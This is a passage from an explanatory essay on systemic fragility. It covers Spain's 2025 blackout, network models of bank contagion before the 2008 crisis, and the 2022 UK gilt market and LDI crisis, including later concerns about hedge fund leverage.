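The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the government and some experts reject a connection between the blackout and these policies. Critics can point to the small number of conventional generators running and to wind and solar plants that did not respond to voltage. But Red Eléctrica (2025) notes that more than 40 conventional units required to control voltage were connected. The grid also had more inertia (resistance to sudden changes in frequency) than recommended.

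Albustami and Taha conclude that renewable generation was not the direct cause of the blackout, but that grids with more of it are more likely to run at high voltage with small margins. Their simulation suggests that how the renewable plants operated mattered more than how many there were. Even so, a grid with fewer of these plants would have depended less on having the right rules for operating them.

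The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, president of their association, accused it of running the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional, synchronous generation and of ignoring earlier warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Red Eléctrica denies fault and blames generators that did not control voltage or that disconnected incorrectly. It adds that the final report does not list its scheduling among the causes.

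Both sides may be right about the facts, because either more generators or better performance from those already running might have prevented the blackout. ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign liability, and Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, did not assign any. Xinhua's *Spain identifies systemic weaknesses behind 2025 blackout, urging grid reform* (2026) reported that the CNMC did find shortcomings in operations, real-time monitoring and coordination between grid operators.

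### Reforms by late 2026

The main reform lets renewable plants control voltage actively. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 gigawatts of renewable capacity for this service, over 46% of the 32.5 gigawatts that could provide it. About 5 gigawatts had joined in three months, and operators were relying less on gas plants to keep the grid within its technical limits. If the service works as intended, it can make the grid both safer and more efficient.

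The government, the CNMC and Red Eléctrica have introduced dozens of other measures on voltage. Vélez (2026), in *Gobierno, CNMC y Red Eléctrica suman decenas de medidas*, argues that the number of new rules supports the idea of a legal gap at the time of the blackout. ENTSO-E's experts also recommended better relay settings, smoother changes in output and a common European voltage range. The problem extends beyond Spain. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

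Preparation for the next blackout is less advanced. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power. RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a case against Spain the same month for failing to update its electricity crisis plan, which had been due in January, and gave the government two months to reply.

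## Banks before 2008: safer individually, riskier together

In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many banks got into trouble at the same time because they had made similar investments. Falling house prices in the United States led to mortgage defaults, which reduced the value of securities that banks around the world had bought. Nobody could be sure which banks had lost most, so banks became reluctant to lend to one another. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, governments rescued several of the world's largest banks.

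Like the Spanish power plants that disconnected in 2025, the banks had a risk in common, partly because each had sensibly tried to reduce its own risk.

### Thin capital and short-term loans

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes, and it is the bank's buffer against losses. In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008), Gai and Kapadia put capital at 4% of assets, based on the 2005 accounts of large international institutions. A bank with 4% capital holds £25 of assets for every £1 of capital, a leverage of 25. If the assets lose 4% of their value, the capital is gone. But thin capital raises the owners' return in good years. If £100 of assets earns a profit of £1, the owners make 25% on capital of £4 but only 12.5% on capital of £8.

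In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May described how this slack had shrunk. Banks in Britain and the United States had been reducing capital relative to assets for at least 150 years and cutting liquid assets, which they could quickly turn into cash, for at least 50. Before the crisis, banks relied more on borrowing from financial markets, much of it short-term, and bought more structured credit (securities made from bundles of loans). Perhaps two-thirds of the growth in their balance sheets over recent decades came from claims on other financial firms rather than on households and ordinary businesses.

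Banks also managed their risks with the same value-at-risk models, which estimate from past price movements how much a bank could lose on a bad day. A flaw in a shared model can mislead all its users at once. Haldane and May accept that each bank had good reason to diversify. But as banks spread their money over the same assets, the banking system became less diverse.

### Five banks and five assets

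Haldane and May illustrate the problem with a model with as many banks as types of asset. Each asset has a small chance, *ε*, of falling so far that a bank holding only that asset would fail. The assets rise and fall independently.

Suppose there are five banks and *ε* is 1%. If each bank holds a different asset, all five fail together with probability 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If every bank holds a fifth of each asset, the banks are identical, so either all of them survive or all of them fail. Haldane and May give the probability of failure for *N* identical banks as

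*N*^*N* × *ε*^*N* / *N*!

With five banks, this is 3,125 × 0.01⁵ / 120, or about 2.6 in a billion.

| | Each bank holds one asset | Every bank holds all five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 1 in 100 | 2.6 in a billion |
| Chance that all five fail | 1 in 10 billion | 2.6 in a billion |
| Expected number of failures | 0.05 | 0.000000013 |

If all five banks hold the same mix of assets instead of separate portfolios, a joint failure becomes 26 times more likely. Haldane and May conclude that sharing the same mix makes each bank safer but greatly increases the risk to the system. However, it also cuts the expected number of failures by a factor of nearly four million. A collapse of all five banks would be much worse than five separate failures, because no healthy bank would be left to take over the lending. But on these numbers, a joint collapse would have to do about 20 million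 times as much harm as a single failure before separate portfolios became the better choice.

The numbers depend on how assets lose value. The formula holds if each asset is equally likely to end up anywhere between worthless and some maximum value, and a bank fails when its holdings are worth less than 1% of their maximum. A diversified bank then fails only if all five assets lose at least 95% of their maximum value. A real bank with 4% capital would fail after much smaller losses.

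Suppose instead that each asset has a 1% chance of becoming worthless and otherwise keeps its value. A bank with a fifth of its money in each asset loses 20% if any one of them collapses, which is five times its capital. Its chance of failing is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, compared with 1% for a bank that holds a single asset. If all five banks hold this same mix, they all fail together. Diversification then makes both the individual banks and the system less safe. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found a similar switch in their models, where diversification became harmful once about 2% of shocks came from a heavy-tailed distribution.

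The calculation also assumes that the assets fail independently. If a national housing slump hits all five assets once in a thousand years, diversified banks fail together at least that often. A bank that used the figure of 2.6 in a billion would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 400,000. Holding separate portfolios would not prevent the joint failure, because the slump hits every asset. Diversification would still make each bank safer, but by far less than the formula implies.

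The five-bank example therefore shows that diversification can make joint failure more likely, but not that banks should not have diversified. The case against the banks of 2008 is stronger because they held similar assets that could lose value together, and had little capital. Haldane and May also offer what they call tentative evidence from real firms. Over the previous decade, the five largest banks had become more concentrated in their assets than the five largest hedge funds, and the banks were in much more trouble.

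### How trouble spreads between banks

When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money. In Gai and Kapadia's model, each bank has capital equal to 4% of its assets, and loans to other banks make up 20% of its assets, split evenly among its borrowers. A failed borrower repays nothing. With four borrowers, each loan is 5% of the lender's assets, so one default wipes out its capital. With eight, each loan is 2.5%, so the lender survives one default but not two. Losses on loans tend to weaken as they spread, because a failed bank's lenders share them.

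Losses from falling prices grow as they spread. When a failed bank's assets are sold, their market price falls, and other banks have to value their own holdings at the lower price. Gai and Kapadia assume that selling a tenth of the system's assets cuts their price by 10%. On that assumption, if 49 of 1,000 banks failed and sold everything, the price would fall by about 5%. These assets make up 80% of what the other banks hold, so the fall would use up all their capital even if none of them had lent to a failed bank. Haldane and May think falling prices are almost certainly more important than losses on loans.

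Banks can also get into trouble when other banks stop lending to them. A bank that fears a shortage of cash calls in its loans to other banks or shortens them. Those banks then run short of cash and do the same. Haldane and May note that many people consider this the most important feature of the crisis.

*Stability and Complexity in Financial Ecosystems* (May, 2014) gives a rule for when banks shorten or call in their loans as confidence falls. Confidence in the system, *C*, is the share of all assets' original value that remains, multiplied by the share of interbank loans that banks have not withdrawn. Each bank has a health score between 0 and 1, based on what its assets are still worth and how much of its debt it could repay immediately. Two banks replace their long-term loans to each other with short-term ones if the product of their scores is below 1 − *C*, and call in all their loans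 if it is below (1 − *C*)².

Suppose two banks each have a score of 0.5, so the product of their scores is 0.25. If assets have lost 10% of their value and banks have withdrawn 20% of loans, *C* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The product is below 1 − *C*, which is 0.28, so the two banks shorten their loans. If withdrawals reach 50%, *C* falls to 0.45 and (1 − *C*)² rises to 0.30, which is also above the product, so they call in all their loans. They stop lending because other banks have, even though neither of the two has become less healthy.

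### Links that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Gai and Kapadia finished their draft in March 2008, six months before Lehman failed. They simulated 1,000 banks linked at random by loans, and varied the average number of links per bank. They ran 1,000 simulations for each average. In each one, they wiped out all of one random bank's assets except its loans to other banks, and counted it as contagion if more than 5% of banks failed.

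When banks had very few links to each other, failures could not spread. With three or four links per bank, contagion broke out in about 80% of runs. With more than eight, it broke out in at most five runs out of 1,000, but every bank failed whenever it did. Most banks with that many borrowers can survive one default, but once several banks have failed, a well-connected lender has probably lent to more than one of them. Gai and Kapadia call this tendency "robust-yet-fragile", much as Carlson and Doyle described their optimised forest.

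Real banking systems seem to have more links than this. Gai and Kapadia cite an average of 15, which would make contagion from a single failure extremely rare. But a recession can erode every bank's capital, and their simulations show that the risk then rises quickly. In a later version, Gai and Kapadia (2010) added that the system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone. NASA had made a similar mistake when it took reassurance from shuttle flights that survived falling foam.

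Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the best pattern of lending depends on the size of the shock. In their model, each bank must pay depositors and certain other creditors before it repays other banks. What remains after those first payments is its spare liquidity. The best pattern changes when the shock exceeds the combined spare liquidity of all the banks.

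Suppose ten banks each have £1 million to spare and owe each other enough for losses to pass between them. One bank then loses either £8.5 million or £12 million.

| Pattern of lending | Failures after a loss of £8.5 million | Failures after a loss of £12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes only the next one, in a ring | 8 | 10 |
| Every bank owes all the others | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

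When every bank owes all the others, the smaller loss uses up the stricken bank's own £1 million, and the other nine share the remaining £7.5 million. That is about £0.83 million each, which they can afford. With the larger loss, each would have to absorb £1.22 million, so all of them fail. Two separate groups do worse after the smaller loss, because the stricken bank's group has only £5 million to spare, but better after the larger one, because the other group pays nothing. The loss that the stricken bank's group cannot cover falls on its depositors and other senior creditors.

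A regulator therefore cannot choose the best network without some idea of how large the shocks will be. But in any network where banks owe and are owed equal amounts, the system becomes more fragile if all interbank debts grow in the same proportion. This makes the growth of lending within the financial system before 2008 harder to defend than diversification.

An earlier version, by Acemoglu and colleagues (2013), explains why banks might create too much of this risk. Each bank considers how its decisions affect its immediate creditors, because they can charge it more for a risky loan, but it ignores the effect on those creditors' own creditors. The resulting cost to the rest of the network is an externality.

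### May's stability condition

The idea of studying banks as an ecosystem grew out of May's earlier work on food webs. In the 1960s, many ecologists thought that communities with more species and more links between them were more stable. In 1972, May showed that large random networks behave in the opposite way. Suppose each species would return to its usual numbers if left alone. With *m* links per species on average, and links of average strength *α* compared with each species' own tendency to recover, the whole network is stable only if

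*m* × *α*² < 1

With ten links per species and a strength of 0.3, the number of links times the strength squared is 0.9, so small disturbances die out. With twelve links it is 1.08, and a small disturbance can grow even though no single species has changed.

Applied loosely to banks, the condition helps explain why extra links can be good or bad. If a bank spreads the same lending over more borrowers, each link weakens and the product falls. A total strength of 3 gives a product of 2.25 over four links, but only 0.56 over sixteen. If the bank instead adds loans of the same size, each extra link brings the system closer to instability. Similarly, in Gai and Kapadia's model, extra links protect a bank from a single default unless its total interbank lending grows faster than the number of links.

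### Can a food web say anything about a bank?

In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson compares Haldane and May's models to a paper plane, which can help people understand how aircraft fly, but nobody would board one scaled up to the size of a 747. In models of complex networks, a tiny change in what counts as a link or an infection can turn a stable system into an unstable one. Links between financial firms can also change instantly, unlike those in standard models of food webs. Johnson wants researchers to test such models rigorously against market data before using them to recommend policies.

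Johnson mainly criticised a model by Caccioli, Marsili and Vivo that Haldane and May had used. The model describes a market for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Adding more kinds of derivative makes this market more efficient but brings it to a critical point, where the volume of trading can swing violently. If real markets behaved this way, they would be a clear example of efficiency creating fragility. However, Caccioli and colleagues had warned that applying the model to real markets would require parameter estimates that would be hard to obtain.

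The economist Thomas Lux defended the approach in an article published alongside Johnson's. He thought that networks with similar structures may respond to shocks in similar ways, though he did not think that banks behave like predators and prey. Economists had concentrated on the individual bank or investor and missed properties that appear only in the system as a whole. Lux agreed that researchers needed better data on the links between banks and a better account of how banks choose those links.

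May also acknowledges that real food webs are not random, because evolution has removed the arrangements that did not last. Banks have had much less time to go through this selection, and governments rescue the largest of them. Haldane and May call the result "survival of the fattest".

Gai and Kapadia's model keeps lending links fixed during a crisis, on the grounds that banks have no time to react. Johnson's objection is reasonable here, since banks did react in 2007 and 2008 by withdrawing loans. May's model of confidence lets links change, but it needs testing too. Simulations based on actual or estimated interbank lending give mixed support for chains of default. Gai and Kapadia report that studies found limited scope for contagion after a single failure in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. The crisis would be hard to explain by losses on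 loans alone.

Advice about links between banks is therefore less reliable than advice about capital. Whether more links help depends on the size of the shock and which kind of contagion dominates. More capital reduces contagion in both Gai and Kapadia's simulations and Haldane and May's simpler model.

### Why calm markets can be dangerous

The economist Hyman Minsky argued in the 1970s that financial stability eventually undermines itself. After several calm years, lenders and borrowers become more optimistic and take larger risks, until a modest setback can cause a crisis. Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov later described a related "volatility paradox", in which low volatility (small movements in prices) can make a crisis more likely.

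A bank whose capital is 12% of its assets, and whose assets typically move by 4% a year, can survive a fall three times the usual size. If volatility halves to 2% and the bank borrows more until its capital is only 4% of its assets, it can survive a fall only twice the usual size, although markets are calmer. If volatility then returns to 4%, an ordinary bad year is enough to wipe out its capital.

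Value-at-risk models can encourage a bank to take larger positions when markets are calm, even if its managers are no more optimistic than before. Suppose a bank's loss limit allows it to hold £400 million of shares when they typically move by 1% a day. If daily movements fall to 0.5%, the same limit allows £800 million. When movements return to 1%, the bank has to sell half its shares. Other banks with similar models have to sell at the same time, which lowers prices further and increases volatility again.

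Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether calm markets precede banking crises. They collected stock prices from 60 countries up to 2010, going back as far as 1800 for Britain and the United States. Their sample covered 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises. They measured each year's volatility from monthly returns and compared it with a long-run trend calculated only from earlier years.

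Once Danielsson and colleagues controlled for factors such as inflation and government debt, long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. A 1% fall in volatility below its trend, averaged over the previous five years, raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01%. The effect was smaller when averaged over one year (0.64%) or ten (0.84%). They suggest that people need several years of calm to change their behaviour, but that after a decade the calm no longer seems unusual.

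They also found signs of the process that Minsky described. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, low volatility tended to come before unusually high lending. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, it tended to come before higher leverage in the financial sector, even after they accounted for lending.

As a warning signal, low volatility scored 76% on a scale where 50% is no better than a coin toss and 100% is perfect. On data from an earlier study of credit booms, it scored 80% alone and 85% combined with credit growth. These scores are respectable, but crises are so rare that most alarms would still be false. A signal of about this quality might catch 70% of crises but also go off in 30% of other years. In a country with one crisis every 37 years, which Danielsson and colleagues give as typical of richer countries, only about one alarm in 16 would be right.

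The relationship does not hold in every sample. Danielsson and colleagues found no significant effect between 1800 and 1913, when stock markets mattered less and most banks were partnerships whose owners had different reasons to take risks. They also found none in 24 richer countries between 1967 and 2006, with either of two lists of crises, but the effect reappeared when they studied the same countries over the full period. It also remained when they left out the major global and regional crises. The study supports Minsky's hypothesis better than a few examples could, but it cannot rule out that something else caused both the calm and the crises.

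### Bank rules since the crisis

After 2008, regulators agreed the Basel III international standards, which raised the minimum for the most reliable form of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. The standards also added further capital buffers and required banks to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals, which makes them less likely to sell other assets in a hurry or call in loans.

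The standards also require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Haldane and May had argued for this by comparing such banks to the "super-spreaders" of an epidemic. They thought regulators had been wrong to aim for the same chance of failure at every bank, for instance 0.1%, because some failures damage the system far more than others. They also wanted capital requirements to rise in booms and fall in recessions, and Basel III allows national regulators to do this. Their proposal that regulators encourage banks to differ from one another has had less influence on the rules.

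According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the rules that American regulators had proposed or adopted since 2025 would together cut required core capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. The cut would be about 6% for the largest banks. A 2023 proposal would have raised requirements for large banks by 9%. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower requirements reduce banks' costs and could lead to more lending, but that too little capital makes failures more likely.

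The United States also tests each year how its largest banks would cope with a hypothetical recession. In the June 2026 test, their combined capital fell less than in any test since a 2020 reform (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). In September, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite comments each year on its scenarios and models (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The Federal Reserve Board (2026) wants the tests to be more open and the resulting capital requirements to change less from year to year.

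Outsiders who can examine the models may find errors in them. But banks could also use what they learn to choose assets that do well in the tests. If many banks made the same choices, their holdings would become more alike, exposing them together to any danger the scenarios left out. Averaging also has a drawback, because it halves the first-year effect of a sudden rise in estimated losses.

Bank capital rules do not cover every investor who borrows heavily. Lenders can also force leveraged funds to sell at the same time, as happened to British pension funds in 2022.

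## British pension funds and the gilt market in 2022

British government bonds, known as gilts, are among the safest investments in the country, and pension schemes had bought them largely to reduce risk. But many schemes held them through funds that bought gilts partly with borrowed money. When gilt prices dropped in September 2022, lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds had to sell gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Within five days, the Bank of England began buying gilts to stop this cycle.

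### Why pension schemes borrowed

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, however its investments perform. The amount it needs today to keep that promise depends on interest rates. Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, gives the example of a scheme that must pay £100, adjusted for inflation, in 40 years' time. With inflation at 2% and an interest rate of 3%, it needs about £68 now. If the interest rate falls to 2.5%, it needs about £82 for the same pension.

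Long-dated gilts protect a pension scheme when interest rates fall, because their prices rise along with the value of the pensions it owes. But a scheme with a deficit can't expect to close it with gilts alone, so it also needs shares and other assets with higher returns. According to Wilkins (2024), in *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*, more than 40% of British defined-benefit schemes were in deficit in August 2021.

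Borrowing allowed pension schemes to hold enough gilts to track their liabilities more closely while keeping money in other investments. A liability-driven investment (LDI) fund takes money from a scheme, borrows more and buys gilts with the total. It borrows mostly through repo, in which it hands gilts to a lender in return for cash and agrees to buy them back later. A scheme with £100 might put £33 into a fund that holds £100 of gilts, which leaves £67 for other investments. The scheme's assets then rise and fall more closely with its liabilities, which lowers the risk of a growing deficit. By the end of 2021, LDI strategies in Britain covered about £1.4 trillion of assets.

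The drawback is that the scheme may suddenly need cash, even when its finances are improving. Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *LASH risk and Interest Rates*, call this "liquidity after solvency hedging" risk. When interest rates rise, a typical scheme is better off because its liabilities shrink by more than its assets, but its LDI fund loses money and must find more collateral. Hall (2023), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described in a speech how trustees could overlook this risk by spending their meetings on the deficit and the other assets they had bought, and paying too little attention to how a fall in gilt prices would affect their leverage.

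### The arithmetic of forced selling

A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so the price falls when the yield rises. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker note in *What caused the LDI crisis?* that a one-percentage-point rise in yield cuts the price of a 20-year gilt by roughly 20%. The table shows a fund that starts with £100 of gilts, £33 of which it financed with its own money, and tries to keep its leverage at about 3.

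| | Gilts | Debt | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £100 | £67 | £33 | 3 |
| After yields rise by one point | £80 | £67 | £13 | 6 |
| After selling £41 of gilts | £39 | £26 | £13 | 3 |

The fund loses a fifth of its gilts' value and then has to sell just over half of what remains. The sales pay off debt until it is back in proportion, but they don't recover the loss. A fund that keeps its leverage at *L* must sell *L* − 1 times whatever it loses. This means an unleveraged fund need not sell anything, a fund with leverage of 2 must sell as much as it lost, and a fund with leverage of 3 must sell twice as much. About £14 of new money from the pension scheme would restore the fund's leverage as effectively as £41 of sales.

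Sales by many funds at once also lower the price of gilts. Suppose each £10 of sales costs the funds another £3 on the gilts they still hold. At a leverage of 3, they must then sell £6 more. That costs them £1.80 and forces a further £3.60 of sales, and so on until they have sold £25 in total. If each £10 of sales cost them £5 instead, every round would be as large as the one before, and the selling would continue until the funds ran out of gilts or somebody intervened. The ratio of each round to the one before, 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second, works like the branching parameter for cascading failures in power grids.

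Most real funds had borrowed less than the one in the table. Pinter and colleagues put the average leverage of LDI funds below 2 at the start of September 2022, rising to 2.7 in the week of the crisis.

### Five days in September

On 22 September, the Bank of England raised its interest rate by half a percentage point and announced that it would start selling its gilts in October. The next day, the government announced large tax cuts in the "mini-budget". By 28 September, the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by 1.3 percentage points, which Wilkins describes as three times any comparable move in the past. Ordinary 30-year gilts had lost 24% of their value and inflation-linked ones 38%. A fund with leverage of 3 that held only 30-year inflation-linked gilts would have lost all its money.

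LDI funds typically kept enough in reserve for a rise of about one percentage point in gilt yields. Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues estimate in *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* that lenders and derivatives counterparties demanded about £66 billion from LDI and pension funds between the mini-budget and the Bank's intervention. About 80% of this related to repo.

The pension schemes had plenty of assets, but many could not get them to their liability-driven investment (LDI) funds in time. Pinter and colleagues compare two ways for a scheme with £100 to hold £150 of gilts. If the scheme borrows £50 itself, a 20% fall in prices leaves it with £120 of gilts and a £50 debt. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall leaves the fund with £120 of gilts and a £120 debt, so the scheme's £30 is gone. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but the fund can't use it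 until the trustees agree to send it.

The delay was worst in pooled funds, which manage money for many smaller schemes and made up 10–15% of the LDI market. Their investors usually had a week or two to send more money, as Breeden (2022) explained in *Risks from leverage*. They also had a reason to hold back, because a scheme that added money would bear the full cost of its contribution but share the benefit with the fund's other investors.

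Few other investors were ready to buy. Pension and LDI funds, the largest holders of long-dated inflation-linked gilts, were the usual buyers, but they were now selling. In *Fire sales of safe assets*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) found signs that hedge funds, which had profited from the fall and could have stepped in, waited for prices to reach the bottom. The damage also reached people with no connection to the funds. Lenders withdrew around 40% of mortgage deals after the mini-budget because they could no longer price them.

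### The Bank of England steps in

On 28 September, the Bank said it would buy long-dated gilts for 13 trading days, until 14 October. It added inflation-linked gilts on 11 October. The Bank bought only at relatively distressed prices, so that investors who could manage without its help would do so. It spent £19.3 billion in total and had sold all the gilts by 12 January 2023.

The Bank of England ended its gilt purchases on the planned date, although some investors pressed for an extension. Pinter and colleagues think a fixed deadline can work better than an open-ended promise, because it gives pension schemes a reason to send money to the funds and other buyers a reason to return. The funds sold faster as the deadline approached. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in *Leverage and liquidity backstops* (2022) that, in the longer term, investors who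 expect a central bank to rescue the market may take more risk.

Estimates of how much the funds sold range from £6 billion to £37 billion, mostly because researchers counted different sellers over different periods.

| Estimate by | Sellers | Period | Gilts sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henning and colleagues | LDI and pension funds | 23 September to the start of the intervention | £6 billion |
| Henning and colleagues | LDI and pension funds | The intervention | £37 billion |
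| Pinter | LDI managers, pension funds and insurers | 23 September to 14 October | Over £36 billion |
| Pinter and colleagues | LDI funds only | Five weeks from 23 September | £25 billion |

The £25 billion excludes gilts that pension schemes sold directly, and counts gilts at face value rather than sale price. Pinter's total is no higher than that of Henning and colleagues, even though Pinter includes insurers. One likely reason is that Pinter treats each asset manager as a single firm, so purchases by a manager's other funds cancel out some of the sales by its LDI funds.

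Selling was highly concentrated, with three firms accounting for over 70% of sales to the main gilt dealers in Pinter and colleagues' sample. The funds used most of the proceeds to repay debt. Henning and colleagues found that repo borrowing had fallen by about £25 billion, or 12%, by 14 October. Pinter and colleagues, who followed LDI funds until the end of October, put the reduction at £33 billion.

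### Was the budget the main cause?

Wilkins, who also sat on the Financial Policy Committee, thinks the rise in yields began with investors' doubts about the government's finances. The sales figures partly support this view. Before the Bank stepped in, LDI and pension funds had sold only about £6 billion of gilts, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. They did most of their selling later, when the Bank was buying.

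However, the funds sold so little at first partly because they could not find buyers. Reports from traders that week suggested that at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts would soon have to be sold, and dealers who expect sales on that scale will offer less for gilts beforehand. When the Bank of England announced that it would buy gilts, yields fell sharply, although the government had not yet changed its budget.

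Pinter and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the budget from that of forced selling by comparing gilts of very similar maturity in the same hour of the same day. The budget should have affected these gilts equally, so any gap between those that LDI funds held heavily and those they did not would reflect forced selling. The gap peaked at 6.87% and had closed by the end of October, which is consistent with the sellers needing cash rather than knowing something bad about the gilts.

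From this they calculate that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices in the days after the mini-budget. They call the last step a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the result depends on which price fall the gap is compared with. The gap is less than a third of the 24% that 30-year gilts lost at the worst point. However, the method misses any effect of the selling on gilts in general, which would make the funds' share larger.

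The budget was therefore the trigger, and the funds' leverage made the fall much deeper. Some people also blamed the Bank of England's plan to sell gilts, but Wilkins replies that yields rose by only 0.2 percentage points on the day the Bank announced it, in line with yields in other countries. Much of the evidence on the crisis comes from people who worked for the Bank, which has the best data but was also a participant.

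Researchers and officials disagree about what made the funds vulnerable. Breeden, then a senior official at the Bank, called the root cause "poorly managed leverage". Pinter and colleagues doubt that overall leverage was too high, because the LDI funds' debt never exceeded 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and pension schemes. They blame the separation of the funds from the schemes, and point out that life insurers, which kept similar debts on their own balance sheets, had less trouble.

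Dutch pension funds provide a rough comparison. According to the BIS, they borrowed less than British funds, relied less on pooled funds and could draw quickly on their own cash. When interest rates rose sharply in the spring of 2022, they met the calls for collateral without difficulty. But they did not face a shock as large as Britain's, so their experience doesn't prove they would have coped with one.

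### What the 2018 test left out

The Bank of England (2018) had tested whether 103 large insurers, pension funds, investment funds and hedge funds could meet sudden demands for cash. It assumed that interest rates jumped by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 percentage point, then compared the resulting margin calls on their interest-rate derivatives with the cash and government bonds they could use.

The shortfalls were £0.16 billion, £0.43 billion and £1.43 billion. The largest shock was four times the size of the smallest but produced a shortfall about nine times as large, which is fragility in the strict sense. Even the largest shortfall was 9% of the total calls, however, and the Bank concluded that there appeared to be no major systemic vulnerability from this source.

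| | 2018 test | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in yields | 1 point | 1.3 points (1.7 for inflation-linked gilts) |
| Demands for cash | About £16 billion | About £66 billion |
| From derivatives | All of it | About £13 billion |
| From repo | Not counted | About £53 billion |

Leaving out repo, which produced four-fifths of the demands in 2022, was a worse error in the test than underestimating the shock. The Bank had listed repo among the test's omissions and had asked for better data. It called a one-point rise severe because ten-year swap rates, a common measure of interest rates, had not risen that much in a single week since at least 1990. The actual rise in 30-year yields was only about a third larger. The test's result for derivatives was also close, although it covered different institutions.

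The test also did not include pooled funds, as Wilkins acknowledges. The Bank had assumed that investors with enough assets could use them in time, and this assumption failed most badly for the pooled funds.

### Larger buffers

LDI funds had become safer by the time the Bank stopped buying gilts. They had raised over £40 billion, and Breeden reported in November 2022 that they could withstand a rise in yields well above the one in September. To make this last, the Financial Policy Committee recommended in March 2023 that the Pensions Regulator set minimum levels of resilience for the LDI funds in which schemes may invest. The committee could not require this because, as Breeden explained in *The building blocks of resilience*, it has no direct regulatory responsibility for pension schemes or LDI funds. The funds were based outside Britain, so foreign regulators also had to be involved.

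Larger buffers reduce the benefit of leverage, because a scheme has to keep more money available for its LDI fund and so has less to invest elsewhere. The Bank also began developing a way to lend cash against gilts to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds in a crisis, which would put less public money at risk than buying gilts.

### Hedge funds in the gilt market

Since the crisis, concern has moved to hedge funds. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England Warns of Gilts Risk From Hedge Fund Leverage* reported that they were borrowing a record £77 billion through gilt repo, and that the Bank feared forced selling like that of 2022. By November, they were borrowing about £100 billion, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. A small number of funds accounted for more than 90% of the net borrowing, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report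 highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes*.

Part of this borrowing pays for the basis trade, in which a hedge fund buys bonds and sells futures (contracts to deliver similar bonds later at a fixed price) to profit from a small gap between the two prices. Unlike an LDI fund, the hedge fund is largely protected against a general rise in yields, because it gains on the futures roughly what it loses on the bonds. But it is exposed to changes in lenders' terms. If a fund has £1 of its own money for every £100 of gilts and lenders start requiring £2 per £100, it has to sell half its gilts unless it can find more money.

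The gilt market was tested in 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East. Hedge funds cut their net gilt repo borrowing by £19 billion, or 21%, according to The TRADE's *Bank of England continuing with proposals to cap hedge fund leveraging*. The Bank of England acknowledges in *Gilt edged resilience* that the market absorbed this without notable disruption. The cut implies that borrowing fell from about £90 billion to just over £70 billion, which was not far below the record set a year earlier. In July, the Bank of England (2026) still considered this borrowing high by historical standards.

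The problem is international. In October, Sarah Breeden, by then a deputy governor, described the hedge funds that increasingly hold government debt as "price-sensitive, leveraged, international" (*Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover*, 2026). Hedge funds held a record 7% of US government bonds at the end of 2025. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites market intelligence that hedge funds had helped push up French yields by reducing their leverage. The effect on other countries was limited, and gilt markets continued to work well.

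The Bank is considering minimum collateral requirements for gilt repo, which would stop lenders from asking for almost no collateral in calm periods and then suddenly demanding much more. It is also considering greater use of central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and guarantees the trade. It plans to set out its preferred measures in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026). The hedge fund industry has objected that the reforms could add to market stress, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress*.

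## Supply chains with few spare parts and few suppliers

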